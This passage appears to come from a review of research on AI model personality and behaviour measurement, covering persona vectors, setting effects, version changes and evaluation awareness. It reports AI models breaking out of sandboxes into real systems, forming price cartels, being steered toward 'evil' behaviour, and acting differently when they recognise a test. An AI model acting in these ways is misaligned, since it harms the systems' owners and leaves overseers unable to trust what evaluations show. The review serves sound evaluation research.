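The nine agentic traits were resourceful, opportunistic, context-aware, adaptable, collaborative, autonomous, goal-oriented, curious and ethical. All nine were natural in both models, so they do not distinguish the two. The evidence is the models' answers to questions such as how they would proceed if a fellow agent stopped work before a deadline. Models often describe themselves as better than they are in practice, so a high score for "ethical" here is weak evidence of how a model would handle refunds or cartels.

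A "natural" trait is not necessarily fixed. A trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, so it would count as natural however strong the vector was. To find out whether a natural trait is hard to remove, researchers would have to subtract its vector, which Zeng and colleagues did not do systematically.

The two models differed more on the general traits. Exaggeration, sycophancy and invented facts were easy to strengthen in both, but gpt-oss-20b resisted several changes that worked on Qwen. It also refused to write the "evil" examples that the method needs, so the researchers obtained the "evil" vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b retrained to put finishing a task above honesty and consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average "evil" score to as much as 62. A model can therefore refuse to show a trait and still have the internal means to produce it. One weakness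 of the audit is that gpt-oss-20b scored all the answers, including its own.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used similar vectors to map 275 characters in Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. In all three models, the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant, with reviewers and consultants closest to it and bards and ghosts furthest away. The characters varied along almost the same main dimensions in Gemma's base version, which had not gone through post-training. This suggests that pretraining supplies a range of characters and post-training selects one of them.

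Post-training seems to hold a model only loosely to the assistant character. Conversations about the model's own nature, or with emotionally distressed users, moved the models away from that character, while coding and practical questions kept them close to it. A coding agent is therefore probably less likely to drift than a companion chatbot.

### How far a setting moves the scores

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's questionnaire scores change when the prompt describes a new situation. The situations were six places, such as a bar and a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage and losing a job. Four models and two agent systems completed a Big Five questionnaire with and without these descriptions, which gave 39,240 trait records. Each trait has a maximum score of 60.

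Divorce produced some of the largest changes. GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, while Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12. Direct instructions had a stronger effect. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5 for extraversion when prompted to be highly extraverted and 20.9 when prompted to be the opposite.

The agent systems shifted most. AutoGen and CAMEL both ran on GPT-4o-mini. When the bare model's conscientiousness score fell in a new place, it typically fell by about 2 points. The drop was usually between 4 and 6 points in CAMEL, and nearly 20 in several places in AutoGen. Since the model was the same, the harness must have contributed, so a profile measured on a bare model may not describe an agent built on it.

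It is doubtful whether these changes would affect an agent's work. The prompt tells the model to consider that it has just divorced, so its gloomier questionnaire answers may only mean that it followed the instruction. Yu and colleagues also conclude that models overreact compared with people, but this comparison is unreliable because their text and tables use different scales. In the text, Claude's scores shift by more than 12 points after divorce, while in the table its average coefficient is 0.071, close to the human figure of 0.051.

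Han and colleagues measured behaviour and found that the same assigned personality could have opposite effects in different settings. In the joint decision about artworks, agents told to be extraverted reached agreement in 80 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for introverted ones. In the refund dispute, the extraverted agents reached agreement in only 10 percent and the introverted ones in 20 percent. The effect of neuroticism also reversed. Agreeable agents reached agreement more often in both settings, with 90 percent against 70 on the artworks and 20 percent against 0 in the dispute.

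All the published rates are multiples of 10 percent, which suggests about ten conversations per condition. Each reversal in the dispute may therefore come from a single conversation. Han and colleagues interpret the variation through Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a person's whole range of momentary behaviour. The theory would fit models if the shifts recurred in the same settings, but a few conversations cannot show that.

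A setting can also make different models behave alike. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests they had been told were simulations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

### New versions

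Even a profile that holds across settings can change, sometimes greatly, when the developer releases a new version. Behavioural scores drift with release date, and successive Claude models started forming price cartels and then stopped within months. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine an agent), in which Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent.

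An upgrade can improve a model's behaviour in one area and worsen it in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. As an agent, it was the most willing of the tested models to help with legitimate security work and the least likely to refuse malicious requests. A single tendency to comply could explain both results. An operator who upgraded for more help with legitimate work would also get a model that refuses fewer malicious requests, at least without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products.

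Models from one developer may not share the same principles. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access Claude models and says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

### When a model recognises the test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. This may not hold if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found them in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

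*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's lower figure is consistent with this, because Anthropic counted only cases in which awareness influenced a choice, and a model can consider the possibility without acting differently.

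cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A small effect could matter when models have similar scores. Suppose that an audit finds misconduct in 3.0 percent of one model's transcripts and 3.2 percent of another's, and that awareness affects 43 percent of the first model's transcripts and 32 percent of the second's. If awareness prevents all misconduct and the transcripts are otherwise alike, the rates without it are 3.0 / 0.57, or 5.3 percent, and 3.2 / 0.68, or 4.7 percent. The model that looked better in the audit would then be the worse one in use.

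Awareness of being tested could also have the opposite effect, as when an agent in the vending simulation reasoned that its customers were not real. Under its constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but researchers would have to test whether it does. They could look for an internal direction that corresponds to recognising a test, weaken it, and run the same scenarios again. If the models then ranked differently on a trait, their original profiles would partly reflect how they behave when they recognise a test.
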